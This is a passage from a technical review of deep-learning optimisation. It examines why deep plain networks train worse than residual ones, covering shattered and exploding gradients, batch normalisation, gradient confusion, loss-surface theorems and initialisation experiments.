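For deep networks, the correlation is then roughly proportional to 1/(β√L). This approximation can be far off at moderate depths. For 100 layers and β = 0.1 it gives 1, while the exact product gives 0.7, and for 20 layers it gives 2.2, which is impossible for a correlation. With β = 1, the exact value for 100 layers is 0.1. The table uses the exact products for networks with batch normalisation:

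| Network | 20 layers | 56 layers | 110 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.00000095 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | 0.0032 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Li and colleagues did not scale down the branches in their residual networks, so β = 1 is the closest match. Their skip connections also bypass two layers at a time, which the simplified model does not include. Measuring the 110-layer network's depth as 54 blocks instead of 110 layers raises the correlation from 0.11 to 0.15.

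Balduzzi and colleagues tested the theory on convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers, all with batch normalisation, using random batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images. In the two-layer networks, groups of images had visibly similar gradients. At 50 layers, these groups had disappeared in the plain network but not in the residual one, which had β = 0.1. They also measured the effective rank of the gradients, which is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and equals the number of gradients if they are perpendicular and equally long. As depth increased, the effective rank approached the value for random noise much faster in the plain networks than in the residual ones. The average gradient of a batch also shrank faster in the plain networks, relative to the spread of the gradients, because unrelated gradients largely cancel.

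### Can shattering explain why deep plain networks fail?

Taken literally, the formula overstates how much depth hinders training. It gives a correlation of about one in a million at 20 layers, yet Li and colleagues' 20-layer plain network misclassified only 0.56% of its training images.

Adding layers beyond 20 should also make little difference to the earliest layers, because at 20 layers the part of their gradients that images share is already much smaller than the noise. If m images have unrelated gradients of equal length, the squared length of their average is 1/m of the squared length of each. For all 50,000 training images, that fraction is 0.00002, about 20 times the predicted correlation of one in a million at 20 layers. A further drop in the correlation to 10⁻¹⁷ would hardly be noticeable.

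Depth does change how many layers have very low predicted correlations. L is the distance from a layer to the output, so the last layers of a deep network have the same predicted correlations as those of a shallow one. The correlation falls below 0.00002 at a distance of 16 layers. About five layers of a 20-layer network are at least that far from the output, compared with 41 of a 56-layer network and 95 of a 110-layer network. A network might cope with a few early layers that learn slowly at first, but not with dozens. This would fit the gradual decline that He and colleagues found between 20 and 56 layers, though Balduzzi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

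The formula may also exaggerate shattering in real networks, because it assumes that two inputs share 25% of the units in each layer. If two similar images share 40%, each layer multiplies the gradient correlation by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and 20 layers leave 0.012. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the 25% assumption holds on average with batch normalisation, but that without normalisation the share rises with depth, because inputs become more alike as they pass through a ReLU network. If the angle between two inputs at some layer is θ, that layer multiplies the gradient correlation by 1 − θ/π. Two inputs that start out unrelated then have a gradient correlation of about 0.008 after 20 layers, thousands of times the value in the table. So the halving at every layer describes plain networks with batch normalisation, the kind that Li and colleagues plotted.

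Balduzzi and colleagues analysed shattering only in untrained networks. They expect it to decrease during training and call its effect on training an open problem. Their best evidence that it matters is an experiment in which plain networks of up to 198 layers, initialized to avoid shattering, trained about as well as residual ones.

### Batch normalisation makes gradients explode

In plain networks, batch normalisation also brings back the exploding gradients that careful initialisation had removed. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved this in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* for wide, fully connected networks with Gaussian weights. For every activation function the theory covers, the squared size of the gradients grows exponentially as they pass back from the output. For ReLU and large batches, each layer multiplies it by π/(π − 1), or about 1.467.

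A short calculation gives this number. Normalised values have mean 0 and variance 1. After a ReLU, their mean square is ½ and their squared mean is 1/(2π). Batch normalisation in the next layer subtracts the part shared by all inputs, which leaves a variance of ½ − 1/(2π) = 0.341, and rescales this to 1. During backpropagation, the ReLU halves the squared gradient and the rescaling divides it by 0.341, so it grows by a factor of 0.5/0.341 = 1.467 per layer. Changing the variance of the weights doesn't affect this factor, because the normalisation cancels the change.

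The same calculation reproduces the halving of correlations. For two unrelated inputs, a quarter of the units are active for both, so each layer multiplies the product of their gradients by 0.25/0.341 = 0.733. That is half of 1.467, so the correlation between the gradients halves at each layer even as the gradients grow.

At this rate, gradients grow in length about 46-fold over 20 layers, 46,000-fold over 56 and 1.4 billion-fold over 110. In Poole and colleagues' terms, such a network is in the chaotic phase, with χ = 1.467. Without batch normalisation, the same starting weights would put it exactly at the edge of chaos.

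When Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks of this kind on MNIST, those with more than about 50 layers failed to train at every batch size, and results on CIFAR-10 were nearly the same. The limit was close to 16 times the depth scale 1/ln 1.467, which is about 42 layers for large batches. The explosion depends on the Gaussian weights. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Immer and colleagues, 2023) proved that gradients stay bounded in a simplified batch-normalised network with orthogonal weights and no activation functions.

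Yang and colleagues also recorded the first ten steps of training to see why networks of 10 to 50 layers train despite exploding gradients. The first step largely removed the explosion, leaving gradients of similar size across many layers. Early layers have the largest gradients, so their weights grow the most. Batch normalisation cancels the effect of the larger weights on the forward pass, and it also divides those layers' next gradients by the factor by which the weights grew.

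In deeper networks, this correction is too strong. If a filter becomes 1,000 times as long, its gradient shrinks by a factor of 1,000, and a step of a given length turns the filter only a thousandth as far. Its direction therefore changes a million times more slowly. The early layers of very deep networks hardly move after the first step, which Yang and colleagues consider the main reason, apart from numerical problems, that these networks do not train.

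The rapid recovery would explain why He and colleagues saw gradients of healthy size in plain networks with batch normalisation, if they measured them after training had begun. It also fits Rao and Sohl-Dickstein's finding that the largest curvature of a batch-normalised plain network starts high and soon falls. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients in a 19-layer convolutional VGG network, relative to the size of the weights, levelled out over the first ten passes through the data.

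The limit of 50 layers does not carry over directly to Li and colleagues' networks, which are convolutional and were trained with a different recipe. Their 56-layer plain network misclassified only 0.7% of its training images when it started at the smaller learning rate, and even the 110-layer one classified more than 90% of them correctly. Still, the theory casts doubt on the idea that removing skip connections from these networks shows the effect of depth alone. Li and colleagues plotted the combined effect of depth and batch normalisation.

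### Why batch normalisation helps residual networks

Batch normalisation has the opposite effect in residual networks. De and Smith (2020) explain this in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* by comparing how much the skip path and the residual branch contribute to each block's output.

Without normalisation, each block's branch adds as much variance as the skip path already carries, so the variance doubles with each block and the branch always supplies half of the output's variance. With batch normalisation inside the branch, each branch adds a variance of about 1, regardless of the variance on the skip path. The signal entering block ℓ then has a variance of about ℓ, and the branch supplies only about 1/(ℓ + 1) of the output's variance. In a 110-layer network, which has 54 blocks, this share falls from half in the first block to less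 than 2% in the last. Most blocks therefore start out close to copying their input, and small changes pass through them almost unaltered in both directions.

If this is the reason why batch normalisation helps, then shrinking the branches directly should work as well. De and Smith removed the normalisation and multiplied each branch by a trainable number α. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and chose the best learning rate for each version. In the table, d is the number of blocks:

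| Version | Test accuracy, 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| None, α starts at 1 | 93.0% | Did not train | Did not train |
| None, block output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | Did not train |
| None, α starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| None, α starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

Dividing each block's output by √2 stops the variance from growing, but the branch still supplies half of it. This version failed to train at 1,000 layers, which shows, like the dropout experiment, that keeping the signal's size stable is not enough. The result also agrees with Balduzzi and colleagues' calculation, in which the same division stabilises the size of the gradients but their correlation still falls as (3/4)^L. Batch-normalised variants that did not shrink the branch relative to the skip path, such as those with normalisation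 on the skip path, also failed to train at large depths.

These results weaken the argument that batch normalisation works mainly by smoothing the loss surface and so permitting larger learning rates. De and Smith compared a 16-layer network with and without normalisation at many batch sizes. With small batches, all versions had similar best learning rates, far below the largest stable rates, but the normalised network was still more accurate. The normalised network benefited from larger learning rates only when the batches were large. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network without normalisation, whose branches started at zero, reached 74.9% accuracy with batches of 256 images, compared with 75.0% for the normalised network. With batches of 4,096, accuracy was 70.8% without normalisation and 74.9% with it.

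Combining skip connections with batch normalisation keeps gradients stable in very deep networks. Skip connections alone are not enough, and batch normalisation alone makes deep plain networks unstable. The difference between Li and colleagues' plain and residual networks is therefore not due to skip connections alone.

### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

Uncorrelated gradients need not slow training down. If the gradients of two images are perpendicular, a small step that improves the prediction for one leaves the loss on the other almost unchanged, so SGD can fit the images one at a time. Conflict arises when gradients point in opposing directions. Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this gradient confusion and measure it by the smallest number C ≥ 0 for which

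∇ℓᵢ(θ) · ∇ℓⱼ(θ) ≥ −C

for every pair of different images i and j, where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i. Shattered gradients with a correlation of exactly zero would have no confusion at all.

They proved that confusion limits how low SGD can get with a constant learning rate η. If it stays below C along the whole path, then after T steps the expected loss satisfies

E[L(θ_T)] − L* ≤ ρ^T (L(θ₀) − L*) + ηC/(1 − ρ),

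where L* is the lowest possible loss and ρ is a number below 1. The first term shrinks exponentially and the second one remains. The proof requires a small learning rate and a loss for each image whose gradient is large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. This condition rules out poor local minima from the outset, so the theorem describes conflict between images and not the obstacles that a chaotic surface might contain.

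Sankararaman and colleagues also derived bounds on C for untrained networks, which get worse with depth and better with width. A related result applies to a ball of weights around a minimiser, so it comes closer to the region in Li and colleagues' pictures. It assumes that the inputs are drawn at random from the surface of a sphere and that the weight matrices at the ball's centre do not lengthen any vector. For a small ball, keeping the same guarantee at depth D requires a bound C that grows in proportion to D(D + 2)², which makes it 19 times as large at 56 layers as at 20. This is only an upper limit on confusion, so a looser limit for deep networks allows more confusion but does not prove that it occurs.

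Experiments by Sankararaman and colleagues give more direct evidence. They trained convolutional networks without skip connections or batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, at five depths from 16 to 40 layers, and compared the gradients of 100 pairs of batches after every pass through the data. The deeper networks trained more slowly, and at the end of training the angle between their most strongly opposed gradients was larger. Widening the 16-layer network had the reverse effect and brought its gradients closer to perpendicular. This matches the effect of width on the pictures and contradicts the idea that a loss of correlation between gradients is harmful in itself.

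In further runs with up to 100 layers, either skip connections or batch normalisation alone made deeper networks easier to train, but confusion still increased with depth. With both, confusion stayed relatively low, which is the same interaction that De and Smith found. The clearest differences come from the end of training, so they do not show whether confusion caused the slow training or resulted from it.

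### From the starting gradients to the surface around the minimiser

The two kinds of chaos are related because changing a layer's weights also changes the values it passes on. Schoenholz and colleagues point out that later layers respond to this as they would to a change in the input, so in the chaotic phase small changes to early weights have large effects on the output. If the first-layer weights of a random plain network with batch normalisation change by 1%, the resulting difference grows at a rate of 1.467 per layer and becomes as large as the signal itself within about 30 layers. A 20-layer network would still give a recognisably similar output, but a 56-layer network would give an almost unrelated one. Li and colleagues' pictures change from smooth to rough over the same range of depths.

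The outer parts of the pictures may show some of this sensitivity. At a corner of a standard plot, where both coordinates are 1, the random part of each filter is about √2 times as long as the trained part, so the network there is closer to a random one than to the trained one at the centre. The rough outer region could therefore reflect how random deep plain networks behave, even if the surface close to the minimiser is different.

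The theory for random weights does not hold near the minimiser. Neighbouring points on the default grid are 0.04 apart, so one step changes every filter by 4%. That change would scramble the output of a random 56-layer plain network, and a minimiser with the same sensitivity could not have orderly contour lines around it. The trained 56-layer plain network has orderly contour lines, though they are elongated and closely spaced, so training must have made the network much less sensitive than it was at initialisation.

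The theory cannot describe this change, because it assumes independent random weights, and training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data. Even the first training step changes gradient sizes drastically. The theory also assumes infinitely wide layers, while Li and colleagues' narrow networks have only 16 filters in their first layers, and width strongly affects their pictures of the loss surface.

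Shattered and exploding gradients support one part of Li and colleagues' explanation, that deep plain networks start out with gradients of little use to their early layers. They do not show that these networks start outside a convex basin, because the calculations do not locate the minimiser. Testing whether the gradients and the basin are connected would require tracking gradient correlations, sensitivity and the shape of the surface in the same plain networks throughout training, which none of these studies did.

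## Theorems about the surfaces of residual and wide networks

Calculations for random networks describe the loss surface where training starts. A theorem can cover every setting of the weights, but usually only for a simpler network. Theorems about minima rule out points where an optimiser could get stuck. Theorems about conditioning bound how much the curvature differs between directions, and theorems about convergence bound how long training takes. A surface can have no bad minima and still be slow to train on. For example, a network with one weight per layer has no bad minima, but its surface can have a plateau that takes quadrillions of steps to cross.

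### A chain of single weights

Take the chain from the discussion of sharpness, with input 1 and correct output y. Its loss is

½(w₁w₂…w_L − y)²,

where the factor ½ only simplifies the derivatives. The slope with respect to one weight is (w₁w₂…w_L − y) times the product of the other L − 1 weights. If all weights are small, that product is tiny. At zero weights, the Hessian has eigenvalues of y and −y for L = 2, so there is a way down. For three or more weights every entry of the Hessian is zero, because each second derivative still contains a factor of zero.

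With a skip connection around each weight, the loss becomes ½((1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)…(1 + w_L) − y)². For y = 1, zero weights would already be a perfect solution, so let y be 1.5. At zero weights, the slope with respect to each weight is −0.5 at any depth. The Hessian has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else, so its largest eigenvalue is (L + 1)/2 and all the others are 0.5.

| Weights in the chain | Slope per weight, plain, all weights 0.1 | Slope per weight, residual, all weights 0 | Largest curvature ÷ smallest, residual, all weights 0 |
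|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.149 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 20 | −1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −0.5 | 21 |
| 56 | −1.5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | −0.5 | 57 |

If all plain weights start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, a plain chain of 20 takes almost a million steps to leave the plateau, and a chain of 56 takes about 2 × 10¹⁶. The residual chain of 20, with its weights starting at zero, comes within 1% of the correct output in nine steps.

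*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) finds that convergence time grows exponentially with depth in plain chains of this kind. Its experiments suggest that the same can happen in networks with more than one unit per layer. Kaiming He and colleagues had conjectured exponentially low convergence rates for their plain networks, but those networks used batch normalisation, which stops the signal from shrinking as it does in these chains.

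As in the two-weight example, the skip connections only shift the surface, so the residual chain has the same cliffs and the same plateau, which is now centred on weights of −1. With 56 weights, the equal-weight solution has every weight at about 0.007. If every weight is 0.1 instead, the slope with respect to each weight is about 39,000. The residual chain is easy to train only because it starts close to a solution and far from the plateau.

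### Linear networks near the identity

Replacing each weight by a matrix gives a deep linear network, which has many units per layer but no ReLUs. In *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, Lu and Kawaguchi (2017) gave a short proof that every local minimum of such a network's loss is a global one, even without skip connections. The obstacles are saddle points, such as the point where all weights are zero.

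Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, proved a stronger statement about minima for linear residual networks, which compute (I + A_L)…(I + A₁)x. They assume that the correct outputs come from a linear map R, plus noise. If every matrix A_i has norm below 1, where the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, then every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, so this region contains no saddles. The gradient is a product of the matrices I + A_i, the network's error and the covariance of the inputs. A matrix with norm below 1 cannot cancel the identity, so each I + A_i is invertible, and the gradient can be zero only if the error is zero.

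They also proved that this region contains a solution if the network is deep enough and R has a positive determinant. The norms at that solution shrink in proportion to 1/L, like the weights in the scalar chain. The determinant matters because a chain of factors 1 + wᵢ cannot give a negative output unless a factor passes through zero.

How steep the surface must be depends on the largest norm, τ:

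‖∇f‖² ≥ 4L(1 − τ)^(2L−2) σ_min (f − f_opt),

where f − f_opt is the excess loss and σ_min the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. For 56 layers, the factor in front of σ_min is about 31 if τ = 1/56, but only 1.7 × 10⁻³¹ if τ = 0.5. The guarantee on minima therefore reaches much further than any useful guarantee on slopes. Convergence follows only if the weights stay in the region, which Hardt and Ma did not prove. Real residual networks have ReLUs and fall outside the theorem, but a near-identity start can work for them too. Hardt and Ma trained a convolutional residual network without batch normalisation from weights near zero, and its test error on CIFAR-10 was 6.38%.

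Conditioning depends on how many layers each skip connection bypasses. In *Demystifying ResNet*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2016) computed the Hessian at zero weights for networks whose skip connections all bypass the same number of layers, with or without nonlinear functions in the branches. If each connection bypasses one layer, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature grows without limit as the network deepens, as in the table. If each bypasses two, the ratio does not depend on depth. A scalar version with factors 1 + aᵢbᵢ shows why. At zero, changing aᵢ affects the loss only if bᵢ changes too, so the Hessian splits into 2 × 2 blocks. For y = 1.5, each block has eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5 at any depth. If each connection bypasses three or more layers, the Hessian is zero.

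The basic blocks used by He and colleagues have two layers, which fits this result. But ResNet-50 trains well with three-layer blocks, even though the theorem puts a very flat point at zero weights for them. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation and starts from ordinary random weights, so training need not pass near that point. The theorem describes the curvature only at zero weights, which is a saddle point for two-layer blocks, and does not show that the conditioning stays good during training.

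Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, extended their analysis to convergence in deep linear residual networks whose branches are divided by the depth L. For infinitely small steps, they proved

excess loss at time t ≤ initial excess loss × exp(−2κg(1 − B/L)^(2L−2) t).

Here κ depends on the loss function, g is an average over layers, determined by the starting weights, and B is an upper limit on the size of every branch before the division by L. With B = 1, the factor that contains L is 0.142 for 20 layers, 0.138 for 56 and 0.137 for 110, so extra depth barely slows convergence. The unit of time is based on a learning rate that grows with depth to make up for the smaller branches. The argument also assumes, but does not guarantee, that the branches stay below B throughout training.

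All these results favour small branches. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, give a reason that also applies to nonlinear networks. They expand a residual network into a sum over paths, where a path can either go through or skip each block. A 56-layer network with 27 blocks therefore has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, paths. Unless the branches are scaled down, the output can grow out of control. Dividing each branch by the number of blocks n prevents this, though dividing by √n gave better test accuracy in their experiments. De and Smith's results for unnormalised networks agree with this.

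### Local minima of nonlinear residual networks

With ReLUs, even a small plain network can have bad local minima. If every unit in its hidden layer is inactive for every training image, the output is constant and small changes to the weights don't affect it. *Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets* (Kawaguchi and Bengio, 2018) uses this example to show that a local minimum of a plain network can be worse than the best linear predictor, which has no hidden layers.

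Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, proved that this cannot happen in a network of the form

w·(x + V f(x)),

where f can be any network, however deep. The output equals w·x + (Vᵀw)·f(x), which is linear in w and in Vᵀw. Suppose that the loss is higher than that of the best linear predictor w*. Because the loss is convex in the output, moving w towards w* and Vᵀw towards zero must reduce it. As long as w is not zero, small changes to w and V can produce this movement, so the point is not a local minimum. A separate argument finds a downward direction when w is zero.

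Kawaguchi and Bengio extended Shamir's theorem from a single output to several, under weaker conditions on the loss, which cross-entropy satisfies. They also showed that the loss at any local minimum equals the lowest loss that a linear combination of x and f(x) can reach with f held fixed.

These theorems concern the minima of networks with one skip connection, which runs from the input to just before the output layer. Matching a linear predictor is a modest guarantee, since a linear classifier gets more than half of CIFAR-10's images wrong. The theorems also don't imply that training converges. Shamir points out that the weights could grow forever, and that a point far from the origin can have a tiny slope and still be much worse than a linear predictor.

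Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019), in *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?*, tried to extend the result to a chain of blocks. They found that a block can temporarily increase the error. In one example of a network at a global minimum, the error of the best linear fit is 0.321 on the input data, 0.381 after the first block and zero after the second. A proof that adds one block at a time therefore cannot work.

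Yun and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, every critical point (where the gradient is zero) either does at least as well as the best linear predictor or has a direction of downward curvature. The first condition is that the final features, weighted by the curvature of the loss, vary in every direction. The second is that there is at least one input direction that none of the blocks after the first depends on. This second condition excludes most practical residual networks, because it fails if even one later block depends on every direction of its input. Yun and colleagues also showed, without these conditions, that if every block is close to the identity, no critical point is much worse than the best linear predictor, regardless of the network's size.

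Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Skip Connection Provable to Reform the Neural Network Loss Landscape?*, used a two-layer ReLU network as the standard of comparison, which is far more demanding than the linear predictor. Their theorem covers a deep network with a skip connection around its later layers and a penalty on large weights. If a strict local minimum (one lower than every point around it) is worse than the best two-layer network of a certain smaller width, the barrier around it is low. The upper limit on the barrier's height is proportional to m^((η−1)/n), where m is the width, n the number of input values and η a constant between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, making the network eight times as wide lowers this limit by less than 0.07%, so we can learn little from the theorem about the widths in Li and colleagues' pictures.

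### Flat directions that skip connections remove

Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, studied points where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues because some changes to the weights don't affect the output. If all the weights into a ReLU unit are zero, its outgoing weights have no effect. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Learning slows near these points. A skip connection removes both problems by giving each unit an input of its own, which keeps it active and distinct from the others.

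They trained fully connected networks with 20 hidden layers on CIFAR-100 and estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Early in training, plain networks had the largest share of eigenvalues near zero and learned most slowly. Plain networks also had the smallest share of negative eigenvalues, so their surface was closer to convex by that measure, and flatness was a better guide to slow training than negative curvature.

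Orhan and Pitkow agree that skip connections only move the starting point in linear networks. To test whether the same is true in nonlinear networks, they subtracted the identity matrix from a residual network's starting weights, which was intended to cancel the connections at the start. Performance fell only slightly, and they concluded that the connections also reshape the surface. However, the ReLU prevents a full cancellation. With zero biases, the altered layer computes max(Wx − x, 0) + x, which equals max(Wx, x), while a plain layer computes max(Wx, 0). The input still gets through wherever it is larger than Wx, so the experiment does not rule out a good starting point as the main benefit.

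### Skip connections to the output

Stronger guarantees need many direct connections to the output. In *On the Loss Landscape of a Class of Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) assume that the network has at least as many hidden units connected directly to the output as training images. For almost any setting of the other weights, these units respond differently enough to the images that some choice of output weights fits every label. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it never rises above its starting value along a straight path to that choice. The surface therefore has no bad valleys, meaning that from any point some path leads to a loss arbitrarily close to zero without ever going up.

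Bad local minima can remain if they are flat. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the loss (1 − vφ(w))², where φ(w) = −(w − 1)²/8. At v = w = 1 the loss is 1, and no nearby point is lower. But v can move to −1 without changing the loss, and from there any small change in w reduces it. They also describe a result that, for networks with sigmoid units and at least three different one-dimensional inputs, there are always labels that create such a minimum, however wide the network.

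Nguyen and colleagues' theorem covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU, and gives no bound on how long an optimiser takes to find the path. For CIFAR-10 it requires 50,000 units connected to the output layer, while the 56-layer residual network feeds 64 averaged features into that layer, or 512 at eight times the width. The proof suggests training by leaving the hidden layers random and fitting only the output weights. In their experiments this reached zero training error but classified new images much less accurately than SGD did, so a surface that is easy to descend does not guarantee a good classifier.

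*Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a skip connection removes bad local minima that persist however wide the network is. A student network with a single layer of ReLU units learns to copy a teacher network of the same kind on Gaussian inputs. For one teacher with three units and two inputs, a student without a skip connection has a bad local minimum at every width from three units up. If student and teacher both have a linear skip connection from input to output, every local minimum has zero loss.

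The proof writes each ReLU as max(z, 0) = ½|z| + ½z. A plain student has to fit the teacher's absolute values and its linear part with the same weights, and training can get stuck at a bad compromise between the two. With a linear skip connection, the student can fit the linear part separately. The theorem assumes that the teacher's output weights are positive, that its units respond to inputs in only two dimensions, and that the student is at least as wide as the teacher. It covers only minima where the student's output weights are not negative. Zimmermann and colleagues leave the case of deep networks open.

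### Why very wide networks are almost linear in their weights

For width, the best-known result concerns the network's output as a function of its weights. Consider

f = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_m b_m)/√m,

a two-layer linear network with m hidden units and input 1, whose weights start at +1 or −1 at random. The gradient of f has length √2 for every m. The Hessian of f has eigenvalues of ±1/√m, because each unit's two weights interact only with each other. To change the output by 1, gradient descent has to move the weights a total distance of about 0.7. Over that distance, curvature can change the output by at most 0.063 for 16 units and 0.022 for 128. Many weights share the work, so none has to move far and f stays close to a linear function.

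*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) proved that deep networks behave in the same way if their depth is fixed and their width grows. Within a fixed distance of a random start, the curvature of the output shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width, while its gradient keeps its size. In the decomposition of the Hessian used earlier, all negative curvature of the loss comes from the curvature of the outputs, so the negative curvature shrinks too. This also leads to convergence theorems. Sun and colleagues note that for extremely wide networks, one can prove gradient descent avoids the bad minima and reaches a global minimum.

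The theorem applies to smaller distances than the plots cover, so it does not by itself explain why the pictured surfaces of plain networks became smoother with width. At the edge of a filter-normalised plot, every filter has changed by as much as its own length. In the example, let each weight change by α or −α at random. The linear part of the change in f then has a typical size of 1.4α and the curved part α², whatever the width. At α = 1 the wide network is no closer to linear than the narrow one. Relative to the weights, the neighbourhood described by the theorem shrinks as the network widens, while a filter-normalised plot stays the same size.

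### The ratio of depth to width

Width also reduces random differences between one set of starting weights and another, and here depth works against it. In a plain ReLU network with the usual Gaussian weights and n units per layer, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by the average of 2 max(z, 0)² over its units, where z is a standard normal number. This factor has mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L layers, the squared length still has mean 1, but its variance is

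(1 + 5/n)^L − 1,

which is close to e^(5L/n) − 1 in wide networks. What counts is the ratio of depth to width, or the sum of 1/n over the layers if their widths differ.

Hanin and Nica (2019) proved in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the gradients of fully connected ReLU networks fluctuate in the same exponential way. If depth grows in proportion to width, a network does not become linear in its weights, no matter how wide it gets.

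The CIFAR-10 networks in Li and colleagues' pictures have 16, 32 and 64 filters in their three stages. Treating each filter as one unit gives these values:

| Plain network | Sum of 1/n over the layers | Variance of the squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | 0.72 | 24 |
| 56 layers | 2.03 | 9,300 |
| 56 layers, 2 × filters | 1.02 | 121 |
| 56 layers, 4 × filters | 0.51 | 11 |
| 56 layers, 8 × filters | 0.25 | 2.5 |
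| 110 layers | 4.00 | 65 million |

A variance of 9,300 around a mean of 1 means that the signal nearly vanishes for most random draws of the weights and is enormous for a few. The numbers are too large for the real networks. Each filter operates at many positions in the image, which averages out some of the randomness, and batch normalisation resets the size of the signal at every layer. The order of the numbers is more informative because it matches the pictures, where roughness also increased with depth and decreased with width. By the ratio of depth to width, a 56-layer network needs about three times as many filters to match the 20-layer one. The ratio predicts accuracy less well than it predicts roughness, since even the widest 56-layer plain network had a higher test error than the 20-layer one.

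### Exploding gradients and smooth pictures

Width reduces these fluctuations but not the average growth of gradients. Yang and colleagues predict that gradients explode in plain networks with batch normalisation even at infinite width, yet the widest plain networks pictured had smooth slices of the loss surface.

The theory describes random weights, while the plots are centred on trained ones, which resolves part of the conflict. But the weights near the corners of the plots are mostly random, so from the theory we would expect extreme sensitivity there at any width.

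Averaging over images may resolve the rest. In a sensitive network, a small change of weights can give each image an almost unrelated output while hardly changing the average loss over 50,000 images. The fluctuations that depend on the ratio of depth to width come from the weights, so they can affect all images together, and averaging cannot remove them. That would make narrow deep networks look rough and wide ones smooth, even if both were equally sensitive. It would also fit the evidence that many images share the roughness of the narrow 56-layer network. Plotting the loss of single images for the wide plain networks would test this explanation, because the slices should be rough if it is right.

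## Experiments that train deep networks without skip connections

Li and colleagues wrote that their pictures help explain why skip connections are "necessary for training extremely deep networks". They thought SGD had failed on their 156-layer plain network because it started in the chaotic region, where gradients are uninformative. Other groups have trained much deeper plain networks, so the claim that skip connections are necessary is false as stated. What we can learn about the loss surface from these results depends on what the researchers changed, because a new activation function alters the surface but new starting weights or a new optimiser do not.

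### Weights that make a ReLU network start out linear

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to know whether shattered gradients make deep plain networks hard to train. Gradients cannot shatter in a linear network, because the slope of the output with respect to a given unit is the same for every input, but such a network can compute only linear functions. The researchers' "looks linear" initialization lets a ReLU network start out linear and become nonlinear as it learns.

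Each unit passes on two numbers, max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0), and the next layer's weights for this pair start at w and −w. Because max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z, the pair contributes wz. With w = 0.5, z = 3 gives the pair (3, 0) and contributes 1.5, while z = −2 gives (0, 2) and contributes −1. If training then changes the second weight from −0.5 to −0.4, z = −2 contributes −0.8, and the contribution as a function of z has a kink at zero.

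For a whole layer, let W and −W be the two starting matrices, and let A and B be the changes that training makes to them. The layer computes

(W + A) max(x, 0) + (−W + B) max(−x, 0) = Wx + A max(x, 0) + B max(−x, 0).

This looks much like a residual block, with a linear path Wx and a nonlinear branch that starts at zero. But the linear path comes from the initial weights rather than the architecture, so training can remove it.

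Balduzzi and colleagues trained thin networks, with 8 to 64 filters per layer and up to 198 layers, on CIFAR-10. Each result is an average over ten networks. The ordinary plain network got worse with depth, and at 198 layers its test accuracy was below the 40% that a linear model achieved. The network with the looks-linear start performed about as well as a residual network.

A control with the same doubled ReLUs but ordinary random weights also got steadily worse with depth. The control and the successful network have the same loss surface, so only one of them trained well because of where they started, not because of the overall shape of the surface. The successful network contradicts the claim that skip connections are necessary, but it is consistent with Li and colleagues' idea that a network trains well if it starts in a benign region.

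The comparison by Balduzzi and colleagues has two weaknesses. The looks-linear initialisation also used orthogonal weight matrices, which the control did not, so the mirrored weights may not account for all of the improvement. The comparison also used test accuracy, which depends on generalisation as well as trainability.

### Orthogonal filters and 10,000 layers

At the edge of chaos, gradients keep their size on average, but each layer can still stretch some directions and shrink others. Suppose every layer stretches one direction by a factor of 1.1 and shrinks another by a factor of 0.889. The mean of the squared factors is 1, which is the condition for the edge of chaos. But if these directions line up across layers, 100 layers stretch the first by a factor of about 14,000 and shrink the second to less than a hundred-thousandth of its size.

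A network has dynamical isometry if any small change to its input produces a change of nearly the same length in its output. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, achieved this in convolutional networks by combining orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a signal without changing its length, with tanh, which is almost linear for small inputs.

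They tested the effect on a 4,000-layer network trained to classify the MNIST digits. With Gaussian starting weights, its accuracy was still below 60% after 90,000 steps, or about 60 passes through the data. With orthogonal weights of the same variance, it passed 60% after one pass and reached 95% after about seven. Both runs used the same architecture, so again only the starting point on the loss surface differed.

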